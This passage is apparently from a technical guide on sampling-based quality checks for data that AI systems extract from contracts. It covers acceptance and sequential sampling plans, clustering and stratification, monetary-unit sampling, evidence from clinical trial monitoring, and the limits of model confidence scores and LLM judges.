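An acceptance plan is designed to decide whether to accept a batch, not to measure its error rate, as NIST stresses. For that decision, the sample only has to be large enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 5% one. Estimating a 5% error rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 checks, and estimating it to within one point takes about 1,800.

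The decision sample still gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If 6 of the 306 minor values are wrong, the company accepts the batch and can also report an estimate of 2.0%, with an upper limit of about 3.8%.

*LLM_annotate* (2026), a tool that uses a language model to label the actions of fictional characters, is designed to estimate how accurate the labels are. It shows a person 100 random labels beside the passages they refer to. In the worked example, the researcher rated 95% of them correct, with an interval of 89% to 98%. This is precise enough for a rough estimate, but a company that needed 95% accuracy could not accept the batch, because the interval extends below that.

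In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) measured how much checking is saved by deciding only whether to accept a batch, instead of estimating its error rate. On human-labelled datasets, they compared the sample needed for a confidence interval with the samples needed for several acceptance plans. In the strict setting, a batch with 1% errors should pass and one with 3% should fail, with risks of a wrong decision of 1% and 10% respectively, and the interval had to be accurate to within one percentage point. In the relaxed setting, the error rates were 2% and 5%, the risks were 5% and 20%, and the interval had to be accurate to within two points.

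They then simulated the checks 1,000 times on two datasets whose errors were already known. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences with names marked in them, 6.42% of the sentences had errors. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 2.01% of the reviews had errors. The average numbers of checks were as follows.

| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
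|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, assuming the passing rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Confidence interval, assuming the failing rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |
| Single acceptance plan | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Sequential plan with a maximum | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

The plans correctly rejected almost every CoNLL sample. On IMDB, the strict setting gave mixed decisions because the true error rate lay between 1% and 3%, while the relaxed setting mostly led to acceptance. Klie and colleagues report that the plans can reduce sample sizes by up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees.

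That figure describes the best case well, but it depends on the comparison. The interval and the plan give different guarantees, and a wider interval would have needed fewer checks. The ordinary single plan saved only 3% on CoNLL in the relaxed setting and needed more checks than the cheaper interval on IMDB. Most of the saving came from sequential plans, which stop early, and it was largest when the dataset was clearly bad. A β of 20% is also lenient, since it lets one bad batch in five through.

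Researchers have since developed related methods for language model output, but these answer slightly different questions. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a model can replace a human annotator. It compares agreement in a group that includes the model with agreement in a group of people only, and the model passes if the mixed group's agreement is not meaningfully worse. In simulations, it accepted more valid replacements than earlier tests did, at the same rate of false acceptances. The test evaluates the annotator rather than a batch, and it can't detect errors that the model and the people share, so a model that passed could still produce a contracts table with too many wrong values.

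### Stopping early

Under the plan (306, 10), a reviewer who finds 11 wrong values in the first 60 knows that the batch will fail without checking the other 246. A reviewer who finds a long run of correct values may not need to continue either. Dividing the check into stages can save a lot of work, as long as the plan accounts for the extra stages.

The simplest version is double sampling. The reviewer checks a first, smaller sample and accepts the batch if the sample contains very few errors or rejects it if the sample contains many. If the result is in between, the reviewer checks a second sample. Sequential sampling allows a decision after every fact. The statistician Abraham Wald developed its theory in the 1940s.

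Extending a fixed plan each time an error turns up raises the risk of accepting a bad batch. Suppose a reviewer checks 59 values for the 5% limit and finds one wrong. The earlier table gives 93 as the number of checks needed with one error, so the reviewer continues to 93, finds no more errors and accepts the batch. With another error, the reviewer would have gone on to 124. Each of these sample sizes is correct if chosen in advance, but moving from one to the next gives a bad batch several chances to pass. A batch in which exactly 5% of the values are wrong passes at one of the first three stopping points about 9% of the time, and at one of the first six about 13% of the time, while the company believes its risk is 5%.

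Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, describe a procedure of this kind for firms that want to advertise the accuracy of a database. For 300 records and a 5% error limit, checking stops after 50 records with no errors, 77 with one, 101 with two, and so on. They acknowledge the problem and calculate that, with a maximum of 103 checks, the chance of wrongly claiming "below 5%" stays under 10%. They consider this acceptable for advertising and suggest using fewer stopping points where it is not.

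Restarting the count after an error is worse. The operator in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* waits for 29 clean approvals in a row, and a failure resets the count to zero. An action that fails exactly 10% of the time will still pass, after about 202 approvals on average. Similarly, a company that draws a new sample from an unchanged table after each failure will eventually accept the table.

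A valid sequential plan for the minor fields works like this:

1. Before the first check, fix the tolerable rate (5%), the rate that should pass (2%), the risk of accepting a bad batch (10%) and the risk of rejecting a good one (5%). Also set a maximum number of checks, such as 600.
2. Put the facts in random order and check them in that order, without skipping any.
3. Start with a score of 1. After each right value, multiply the score by 0.98/0.95, which is about 1.03. After each wrong value, multiply it by 0.02/0.05, which is 0.4.
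4. Accept the batch as soon as the score reaches 10, which is 1 divided by the 10% risk. Reject it as soon as the score falls to 0.05.
5. If the score has reached neither number at the maximum, treat the batch as rejected.

The score is how many times more probable the results so far would be if 2% of the batch were wrong than if 5% were. In a batch with 5% wrong values, the score stays the same on average after each check, because 0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.02/0.05) = 1. Because the score also starts at 1 and is always positive, it has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10, no matter how long the reviewer continues or how often anyone looks at the score. In a worse batch the chance is smaller. The same argument, applied to the reciprocal of the score, limits the chance that the score of a good batch falls to 0.05.

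The reviewer accepts the batch after 75 checks if all are right, after 105 if one is wrong and after 136 if two are wrong. The reviewer rejects it if four of the first 25 values are wrong. The average is about 180 checks if the true error rate is 2% or 5%, compared with 306 for the fixed plan. Rates in between take more checks on average, and some samples will run past 306. When every value is right, a zero-error plan at the same risk needs only 45 checks rather than 75. The sequential method also needs only 45 if the company sets the passing rate at 0%, but then a single error drops the score to zero and the batch can never pass.

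Klie and colleagues cap the sample at the size of the corresponding single plan and then apply that plan's acceptance number, which they call an approximation. A bad batch can then pass either on the early line or at the end, so the risk can be somewhat higher than planned unless the designer adjusts the lines. Rejecting batches still undecided at the maximum, as in step 5, avoids this but rejects a few more good batches. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* contains ready-made plans and allows their use on an isolated lot if the lot is large and the expected share of defects is well below 10%. The minor fields meet these conditions if the extraction has gone well.

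Several recent methods for checking AI output give guarantees that hold whenever the checking stops. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person tests a single claim by a language model in rounds. Under a rule fixed in advance, the person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once an evidence score reaches 1 divided by the permitted risk. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies the idea to estimation. The model labels every item, and people check a random selection. An item's chance of selection can depend on everything learned so far, but not on the answer the person will give. The resulting interval for the true rate is valid at any stopping point, so a team can continue until the estimate is precise enough. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies such intervals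 to software testing and finds that they increase the number of tests only by a small factor.

### A case of fifty accepted records

In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (May 2026), Wang used a Xiaomi language model to extract 5.49 million facts about the characteristics of some 410,000 plants, aquatic species and exotic pets from encyclopaedia entries. Each record has a value, a quotation from the entry as evidence, and a label for the model's own confidence, high or medium. Wang drew a sample of 400 records for auditing and rated the first 50 himself, asking whether the value matched the biology of the species and whether the quotation supported it. He accepted all 50.

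With no errors in 50 checks, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. Wang reports that at least 92.86% of the records are acceptable, which implies an upper limit of 7.1%. His limit is higher mainly because it is one end of a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided limit is the right one for judging whether the error rate could be too high. Checking 59 records and finding no errors would have been enough to put that limit below 5%.

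More importantly, the limit applies to only a small part of the dataset. All 50 records came from two of the 39 fields, toxicity to pets (30 records) and toxicity to humans (20), and Wang sampled only high-confidence records. Those two fields contain about 9,000 such records, or 0.16% of the dataset, so the limit does not apply to the other 5.48 million. It does not cover most of the toxicity records either, because the model had only medium confidence in about 10,100 of them, and these are probably the harder cases.

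Even for the 9,000 records, the 5.8% limit needs two qualifications. Wang selected records at random within each field, but rated only the first 20 of the 30 in the human toxicity group. Those 20 are a random sample only if the file was in random order. Pet records also make up 60% of the sample but about 31% of the 9,000, so the check was more likely to miss a problem in the human toxicity field than the combined figure suggests. The separate limits are 9.5% for pets and 13.9% for humans.

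The calculation also depends on Wang's judgements being correct. He designed the extraction process and knew what he was rating, and nobody else has rated the same records. He acknowledges this and calls the result a sanity check. He later rated 50 high-confidence and 50 medium-confidence records from 35 other fields. In this second audit he checked only whether the quotation supported the value, which it did in every case, so the upper limit on the rate of unsupported values is 5.8% for each group.

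The other 350 records in the first sample are public and unrated. Of these, 280 were drawn from the 35 fields without special safety concerns, in proportion to each field's size. At two minutes each, an independent reviewer could rate these 280 in a little over nine hours. If all 280 were right, the upper limit on the error rate for the high-confidence records in those fields would be about 1.1%.

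## Choosing which facts to check

The sample sizes so far assume a single batch in which errors occur independently. In the contracts table, errors cluster in certain documents, and one large contract can matter more than hundreds of small ones. So the company has to decide which facts belong in the same batch and how to sample each batch.

### What belongs in one batch

A batch should contain facts from one model version, one prompt and one type of document, because the overall error rate of a mixed batch can hide a high error rate in one part. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 contracts are old scanned leases. At 14 filled cells per contract, the leases account for 7,000 of the 70,000 values. If 25% of the lease values and 2% of the others are wrong, the table contains 3,010 wrong values, or 4.3%. The table meets a 5% limit, but anyone who works with the leases will find about one value in four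 wrong.

A random sample of 306 from the whole table would include only about 31 lease values. If the lease values were a separate batch, checking 11 of them would turn up at least one error 96% of the time.

The model version matters because an AI vendor can update a model without changing the product's name. For every value, the company should record the model version, the prompt, and the software that converted the scan into text. If someone rewrites the description of the termination notice field halfway through the extraction, the values from before and after the change belong in different batches.

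Each batch needs its own sample, which limits how finely the company can divide the table. With 20 fields and ten types of contract, it would have 200 batches, and even 59 checks in each would take nearly 400 hours. It should make separate batches only where it would act on each result separately, for example by rerunning the leases with a better scanner. It can handle smaller differences within a batch.

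### Errors that cluster in documents

A skewed scan or an overlooked amendment can cause several errors in one contract, while the next contract has none. If the first 13 values checked in a contract are right, the 14th probably is too, so checking it adds little information. Checking one value in each of 14 contracts is more informative than checking 14 values in one contract.

The design effect measures the difference. It is the variance of an estimate under the sampling method used, divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. If a reviewer checks m values in each selected contract, the design effect is approximately

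1 + (m − 1)r,

where r is the intraclass correlation, which measures how strongly errors in the same contract go together. If r is 0, an error in one value says nothing about the others. If r is 1, the values in a contract are either all right or all wrong. An r of 0.1 sounds small, but in a batch with 1% wrong values it means that after finding one error, the reviewer has about an 11% chance of finding another in any other value from that contract.

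With 14 values per contract and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" therefore takes about 690 clean checks instead of 299, or every value in about 50 contracts. Checking 14 values in one contract gives about as much information as checking six values in different contracts.

This figure is cautious for a plan that allows no errors, because the formula describes the variance of an estimated rate. If the contracts' error rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary between groups, 35 contracts (490 checks) are enough.

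The company won't know r before it starts. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, calculate it from the sample, then divide the number of checks by the design effect to get an effective sample size for the confidence interval. This works best when the sample contains many errors. At a 1% error rate, 700 checks would find only about seven errors, too few for a reliable r, so the company should assume a fairly high value when it plans the sample.

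### The cost of opening a document

Checks scattered across contracts are more informative, but they take longer because the reviewer has to open a new contract each time. Researchers have studied this trade-off in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as subject, relation and object (Paris, capital of, France). Software extracts many of these facts from text.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, timed a person checking 50 facts about 50 different subjects, such as people and films, and then 50 facts about only 11 subjects. The second set took much less time because the checker had to identify each subject only once, for example by working out which Michael Jordan the facts were about. The researchers estimated that it took 45 seconds to identify each subject and another 25 seconds to verify each fact.

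In a two-stage design, a program picks subjects at random, with a probability proportional to the number of facts about each, and a checker then verifies a few random facts about every selected subject. In a table of values extracted from contracts, a contract with 18 filled cells would be twice as likely to be picked as one with nine. The checker verifies the same number of values in each selected contract, so every value in the table has the same chance of selection, and the average accuracy across the selected contracts is an unbiased estimate of the table's accuracy.

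On a graph of 2.65 million facts about films, this method took 1.4 hours to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points, compared with 3.53 hours for a simple random sample. The paper's claim of savings of up to 60% comes from this comparison, which used one real run of each method. In simulations the saving was at most about 20%, and on a small graph that was 99% accurate there was almost none. On artificial data, checking time was lowest when the checker verified about five facts per subject, and at ten or more it could exceed the time for a simple random sample.

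The table below shows the same calculation for the contracts, giving the time needed to get the equivalent of 299 scattered checks when r is 0.1 and each comparison takes one minute. In one column, the reviewer first needs a minute to open a contract and find their way around it, so a single check takes the usual two minutes. In the other, that first step takes five minutes, as it might with a slow archive.

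| Values checked per contract | Contracts opened | Total checks | Hours, if opening takes 1 minute | Hours, if opening takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 10.0 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 120 | 359 | 8.0 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 84 | 419 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 68 | 478 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 14 | 49 | 688 | 12.3 | 15.6 |

The best number of values to check per contract is roughly the square root of [(opening time ÷ comparison time) × (1 − r)/r], which is 3 in the first case and about 7 in the second. Three to five is reasonable in both. Checking all 14 is slower than scattered checks when contracts open quickly.

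Reviewers can lose these savings by using a poor stopping rule. Gao and colleagues have the reviewer continue until the confidence interval is narrow enough, but they use the Wald interval, which has zero width when every checked fact is correct. Marchesin and Silvello show that on a graph with 90% accuracy, a reviewer who found the first 30 facts correct would get an interval from 100% to 100% and stop. They recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from about 89% to 100% for the same result, so the reviewer would keep checking.

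An interval that is too wide wastes checking time. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello used a two-stage design to estimate the accuracy of 11,184 automatic links between terms in biomedical abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. An expert checked 2,749 links before the margin of error fell below five points, and the estimated accuracy was 91.5%. Checking a link took 24.6 seconds when the term was new and 13.0 seconds when it was the same as in the previous link. They report that the design took 29% less time than a simple random sample.

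That saving is relative to a simple random sample that also contains 2,749 links. At 91.5% accuracy, about 120 random links would have given the same five-point margin, and checking them would have taken the expert under an hour instead of 13 hours. Clustering cannot explain the difference. The links came from 1,044 groups, each sharing a term, and even if every group had been entirely right or entirely wrong, the margin would have been about 1.7 points. The procedure probably overestimated the uncertainty of its estimate. A team can catch this kind of problem before starting by calculating how many randomly chosen facts would give the same margin.

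### Sampling each stratum separately

If the company knows that some values are riskier than others, it can get a better estimate from the same number of checks by dividing the batch into strata. These are groups of facts that it samples separately because their risk or importance differs. It can define strata by document length, scan quality, field or the model's confidence in each value.

The overall error rate is then a weighted average:

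estimated rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the error rate in the sample from the first stratum and W₁ is that stratum's share of the batch. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is the square root of the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over all strata, where n is the number of checks in that stratum.

Suppose 60,000 of the 70,000 values come from clean files and have a 1% error rate, and 10,000 come from poor scans and have a 10% error rate. The table then has 1,600 wrong values, or 2.3%. The company has time for 600 checks and can divide them in several ways.

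Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the checks as it has of the batch. Neyman allocation makes the number of checks in a stratum proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of values in the stratum and p is the rate being estimated. Larger strata therefore get more checks, as do strata with rates closer to 50%, where each result is harder to predict.

| Method | Checks in clean files | Checks in poor scans | Wrong values found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
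|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 514 | about 86 | 14 | 0.61 points |
| Proportional allocation | 514 | 86 | 14 | 0.60 points |
| Neyman allocation | 399 | 201 | 24 | 0.52 points |
| Poor scans only | 0 | 600 | 60 | no estimate |

Proportional allocation barely helps here, because a simple random sample already contains roughly the right mix. Neyman allocation is as precise as a simple random sample of about 816 values, so it saves seven hours of checking. It requires a guess at the error rates, perhaps from a pilot of 50 values in each stratum. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If both strata had an error rate of 2.3%, the same split would give a standard error of about 0.66 points, compared with 0.61 for a simple random sample.

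The weights are essential when the allocation is uneven. If the reviewer finds 4 wrong values among 400 from clean files and 20 among 200 from scans, the unweighted error rate is 24 out of 600, or 4%. The correct estimate is 6/7 × 1% + 1/7 × 10%, or 2.3%. Counting each checked value as many times as the number of values it represents, 150 for a clean file and 50 for a scan, gives the same answer. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) used this method in *ES-Trace* to test scores that a language model had given to the documentation of code-writing models. People rated a deliberately uneven sample of 230 of the 1,447 items, and the researchers weighted each rated item by the inverse of its stratum's sampling fraction.

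For the same reason, the company cannot apply the plan (306, 10) to an uneven sample. The plan counts errors without weighting them, so it needs a simple random sample or a proportional one.

Stratifying saves more checks when the strata separate right values from wrong ones well. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, measured this on knowledge graphs with known errors. On a graph of sports facts, reaching a five-point margin took an average of 116 checks with an unstratified two-stage sample, 109 with random strata, 54 with strata based on the verdicts of several language models, and 42 with strata based on each subject's true accuracy, which would be unknown in practice. On a more varied graph drawn from Wikipedia, the figures were 224 without strata, 195 with the models' verdicts and 46 with the true accuracies, so the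 verdicts achieved only a small part of the possible saving.

Intuition is a poor guide to choosing strata. Gao and colleagues suggested grouping facts by how many the graph contains about the same subject, because subjects with more facts seemed more accurate. In the 2026 study, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction, and these strata saved little checking on two of the three graphs with known errors.

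The value that the model returned can also define the strata. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, asked language models to grade how relevant documents were to a search, and then estimated the average gap between the models' grades and people's. For one model and collection, this took about 1,045 human checks with a simple random sample but 246 when each grade was sampled separately, because the model made more mistakes with some grades than with others. Stratifying by grade reduced the number of checks by 12% to 76%, and the reduction reached about 85% when the strata also used the probability the model assigned to its answer. In the contracts table, the company could separately sample the "yes" and "no" answers to a question about automatic renewal.

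The same strata increased the number of checks needed to estimate Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. For one model on the same collection, Merlo and colleagues needed 3,025 checks with two strata and 1,298 with a simple random sample. They attribute the increase to one stratum that held more than 85% of the items. A company should therefore decide what it wants to estimate before it chooses its strata.

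Equal samples make sense when a project needs a reliable figure for every stratum. *FactNet* (2026), which presents a very large multilingual knowledge graph, uses 12 strata based on how well resourced a language is and how the software matched a fact to its source. It sampled 350 items from each stratum, limited the number from any one page to reduce clustering, and weighted the results to get an overall figure.

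Strata also help when a table grows. Gao and colleagues treat each update to a knowledge graph as a new stratum, so people check only a sample of the new facts and combine the result with the earlier estimate. This saved up to 80% of the checking time compared with starting again. However, an unlucky early sample can skew the estimate for a long time, and the combined figure can look good even when the newest update is bad. If the company adds 500 contracts a month, it can use this method to report the accuracy of the whole table, but it should still accept or reject each month's contracts based on a sample from that month.

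### Finding errors and estimating their rate

As the row for poor scans in the table above shows, reviewers who spend all 600 checks on the scans find about 60 errors, more than four times as many as in a random sample, and can correct all of them. But they learn nothing about the other 60,000 values, a tradeoff they often make without noticing. If 5% of those values were wrong instead of 1%, there would be 2,400 more errors and the reviewers' results would be the same.

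The opposite mistake is to treat the 60 errors as typical. A manager who hears that 10% of the checked values were wrong may reject the whole table, although its true error rate is 2.3%.

A sample for estimating the error rate must give every value a known, nonzero chance of selection. In a search for errors, reviewers should check the values most likely to be wrong and can change direction as they learn. The company needs both and should keep their counts separate. It might spend ten hours on 306 random values from the minor fields, then use any remaining time on the scans. All errors found belong on the correction list, but only those from the random sample belong in the estimate.

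Searching is also a slow way to clean a table unless the risky group is small. After the 600 checks in the scans, 1,540 of the 1,600 errors remain. Checking all 10,000 scanned values would take about 333 hours and, if the reviewers caught every error, would remove 1,000 errors. That would leave 600 errors, or 0.9% of the table.

Unreadable documents cause a problem for both kinds of check. *FactNet* drew 5% extra items to replace invalid ones, such as those from corrupted pages, and gave the replacements the same selection probabilities. The PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, is stricter. It lets an auditor skip an item with missing documents only if counting the item as wrong would not change the conclusion. Otherwise the auditor should look for other evidence, and in either case should consider why the document is missing. The stricter rule suits the contracts better because if a reviewer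 can't read a file, the AI system probably couldn't either.

### Checking the most important items in full

Some facts are important enough that they should all be checked, not sampled. Under AS 2315, auditors should examine an item individually if they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk for it, such as when the item could by itself contain an error as large as the total they can tolerate. They then remove these items from the population they sample.

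The company has already applied this idea to its five critical fields. It can also apply it to whole contracts, because the place of signing may be a minor detail in most contracts but determine which court hears a dispute over the largest ones. Checking all 15 minor fields in the 50 most valuable contracts would take at most 25 hours.

The company then has to combine the results of the two parts. In the standard's example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 in the 50 items, and projects $60,000 for the population. The auditor adds this projection to the errors found in the items examined in full and compares the total with the tolerable amount. The standard also says the tolerable amount for the sampled part should ordinarily be lower than for the whole account, to allow for errors elsewhere. The company should also set a lower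 tolerable amount for its sampled part, because its reviewers will miss some errors even in the fields they check completely.

### Sampling by value

Monetary-unit sampling bases each item's chance of being checked on its dollar value instead of dividing items into critical and ordinary. Auditors treat every dollar as a separate unit and select dollars at random, so a contract worth $1 million is ten times as likely to be checked as one worth $100,000.

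Suppose the company decides to sample the annual contract values instead of checking them all. The values in the table add up to $500 million, and the finance department can tolerate a total overstatement of $5 million, or 1%. By the rule of three, the number of draws is

3 × $500 million / $5 million = 300,

which is one draw for every $1.67 million. A program lists the contracts, keeps a running total of their values, picks a random starting point in the first $1.67 million, and then selects the contract at each further step of $1.67 million. Every contract worth at least that much is certain to be selected. A contract worth $100,000 has a 6% chance. In a simple random sample of 300 contracts, a $20 million contract would also have only a 6% chance.

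If all the selected values are right, the company can be 95% confident that the total overstatement is less than $5 million, provided that no contract is overstated by more than its recorded value. Suppose instead that one selected contract is recorded at $200,000 but is really worth $150,000. The $50,000 overstatement is 25% of the recorded value, so auditors assume that 25% of the $1.67 million this entry represents is overstated, which gives a projected error of about $417,000. The upper limit on the total overstatement rises to about $5.7 million, so the sample no longer supports the claim that it is less than $5 million. A company that expects a few errors should therefore plan for more than 300 draws.

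The method is weak at detecting values that are too low. If the AI system drops a digit and turns $12 million into $1.2 million, the contract's chance of selection falls from 100% to 72%. A contract with a blank value has no chance of selection. The company can reduce this problem by taking the weights from a different source, such as last year's payments to each supplier, instead of from the extracted values.

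### What clinical trials learned from checking everything

The clinical trial industry checked every value for decades, then tried to check fewer. Hospitals in a trial copy data from patients' charts into study forms. The companies running the trials used to send monitors to compare the forms with the charts, often entry by entry, a practice called source data verification. In 2013 the FDA encouraged companies to focus monitoring on the most important data and processes, an approach called risk-based monitoring.

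Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, looked back at 1,168 trials. Hospitals or monitors had corrected 3.7% of the data after it was first entered, but source data verification led to corrections in only 1.1% of all data. Many of the other corrections came from cheaper methods, such as automatic checks for impossible values.

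A low correction rate doesn't show whether the corrections mattered. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared one trial's results with and without full verification. The hazard ratio for survival was 1.18 either way, but the odds ratio for tumour response was 1.67 with verification and 2.45 without it, so unverified data would have made the treatment effect on response look much larger. Unlike survival, which depends on a date of death, response depends on how someone reads a scan.

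The best evidence on checking less is *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), in which Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues randomly assigned 213 hospital sites in 11 trials to extensive monitoring or to a lighter programme based on each trial's risks. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site. Independent auditors later examined 1,618 patients' records and found at least one major problem in 996 of them, with no clear difference between the programmes. The researchers calculated that extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with major problems by at most 8.2 percentage points.

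These results support checking fewer values, but they do not transfer directly to AI extraction. Monitors were checking data that trained staff had copied, and automatic checks had already removed many errors. Random errors in a trial also tend to affect both treatment groups, so they partly cancel out in the comparison, whereas a single wrong termination notice can cost the company money. The tumour response result is the most useful for the contracts. The company can sample its dates and names, but it should check every value in any field that requires judgement and affects a decision, such as whether a liability cap covers data breaches.

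## Using model confidence and a second model to direct the checks

The company will check its critical fields in full and sample the 55,000 values in its minor fields. The extraction model can report its confidence in each of those values, and a second model can compare each one with the cited clause, which would take people more than 1,800 hours. The company can use these signals to help decide which values people should check. They aren't reliable enough to replace the human check, but they can shorten it, provided that people still check some values at random.

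### Sorting values by the model's confidence

A confidence score may be a number the model outputs when asked, or the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the values are correct, so that 90% of the values with a score of 90% are correct.

Most confidence scores are not calibrated. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence in their answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro (text) and MMMU-Pro (text and images). On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10 percentage points, and the worst model by almost 60.

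The company therefore can't read a confidence of 95% as an error rate of 5%, but it can use the scores to sort values into strata and combine the strata's error rates in the usual weighted average. This estimate is unbiased because the sampling within each stratum is random and the weights are correct. If the scores were meaningless, it would still be unbiased, but stratifying by them wouldn't reduce the number of checks needed.

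Suppose the model is 99% confident in 50,000 of the minor values and 95% confident in the other 5,000, and the samples show error rates of 1% and 12%. The model was far too confident about the 5,000, but the estimate for the whole batch, 2.0%, is still sound. If people checked only the 5,000 less certain values, bounds from Choi and colleagues, which assume nothing about unchecked items, would put the batch's error rate anywhere from 1.1%, if all the unchecked values are right, to 92%, if they are all wrong.

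Choi and colleagues also tested how to divide the checks, using answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave to MMLU-Pro questions. The model got 80.54% right. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could simulate a partial human check 5,000 times and compare each estimate with the true accuracy. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) with 200 human labels, where a label is one person's verdict on one answer. The figures for a simple random sample, and all those in the last column, come from the standard formula.

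| Division of the 200 labels | Typical error | Random labels that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number for each confidence group | 4.56 points | about 75 |
| Simple random sample, no groups | about 2.8 points | 200 |
| In proportion to the size of each group | 2.46 points | about 250 |
| Neyman allocation, with the true accuracies known | 2.41 points | about 260 |

The equal split did worse than ignoring confidence. GPT-5.5 put most of its answers into one or two confidence groups, so an equal split used most of the labels on small groups that hardly affected the total. The proportional split needs no advance knowledge of accuracy and came close to the best possible result, but it saved only about a fifth of the labels. With the contract strata above, a proportional split would save about 5% of the checks and Neyman allocation about a quarter, because the errors there are rarer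 and more concentrated.

A model's answer can predict its mistakes better than its confidence does. When Merlo and colleagues tested what predicted mistakes in language models' relevance grades, the grade was a better predictor than the model's probability for that grade, for all three models on all three collections. On a scale from 0 (no predictive value) to 1, the grade scored between 0.21 and 0.62, and the probability between 0.03 and 0.26. Using both reduced the number of checks by about 85%, from 824 to 115, for one model and collection. That was the best result from trying seven different numbers of strata, but a company would have to choose the number before seeing any results. For another model and collection, the same method reduced the number of checks by only about 20%.

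Low confidence is most useful for finding errors. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) tried several sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small older model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 checks, a stratified method guided by confidence found 70 to 79 mistakes, compared with 17 to 22 in a simple random sample, but it often estimated the model's overall accuracy less well.

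### Having a second model judge every value

A judge model reads each value with its cited passage and accepts or rejects it. It makes mistakes of its own, so people check some of its verdicts and correct the total. Two rates describe the judge. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of right values that it accepts. Its false-positive rate, a, is the share of wrong values that it accepts. If a share r of the values is right, the judge accepts a share

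q = s × r + a × (1 − r), so r = (q − a)/(s − a).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works if the values used to measure s and a resemble the rest of the batch, and if the judge accepts right values more often than wrong ones. The formula divides by s − a, so a small gap magnifies every error in the measured rates and makes the estimate less precise.

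A judge can be accurate overall and still have only a small gap between the rates at which it accepts right and wrong answers. For example, a judge that accepts 98% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones would classify about 840 of 1,000 answers correctly if they came from a model that is right 80.5% of the time.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 805 right answers | 789 | 16 |
| 195 wrong answers | 144 | 51 |

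The judge gives the correct verdict on 840 of the 1,000 answers, or 84%. A judge that accepted everything without reading would be 80.5% accurate, because that share of the answers is right. The judge accepts 98% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones, a gap of only 24 points, so a small error in either rate has a large effect on the estimate of the model's accuracy. If people measured the false-positive rate as 69% or 79% instead of 74%, that estimate would be 84% or 75%.

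Choi and colleagues found judges like this in practice. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs on each set of questions and about 470,000 verdicts. For each pair, they compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate the judge with the number needed to check random answers directly, at the same precision. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5, yet calibrating it would take four times as many labels as checking without a judge. Using a judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. It saved the most, about 31% of the labels, when GPT-5.5 judged a much weaker model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 89% accuracy.

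The judge also costs money to run, so in the six successful pairs it saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from 9 cents to $21.55. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1, and the judge would save money in four of the six.

These comparisons favour the judge because they leave out the time needed to find answers known to be right or wrong. If 5% of the values in a contracts table are wrong, a reviewer would need about 2,000 random checks, or 67 hours, to find 100 wrong values for measuring the false-positive rate. Those checks alone would give the table's error rate to within about one percentage point.

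However, a judge of extracted facts can read the cited clause, while a judge of exam answers has to know the subject. The gap may well be wider for extracted facts, but the company can find out only by testing the judge on the company's own contracts. Even a good judge of returned values can't detect facts that the extraction missed.

### Combining many machine verdicts with a few human ones

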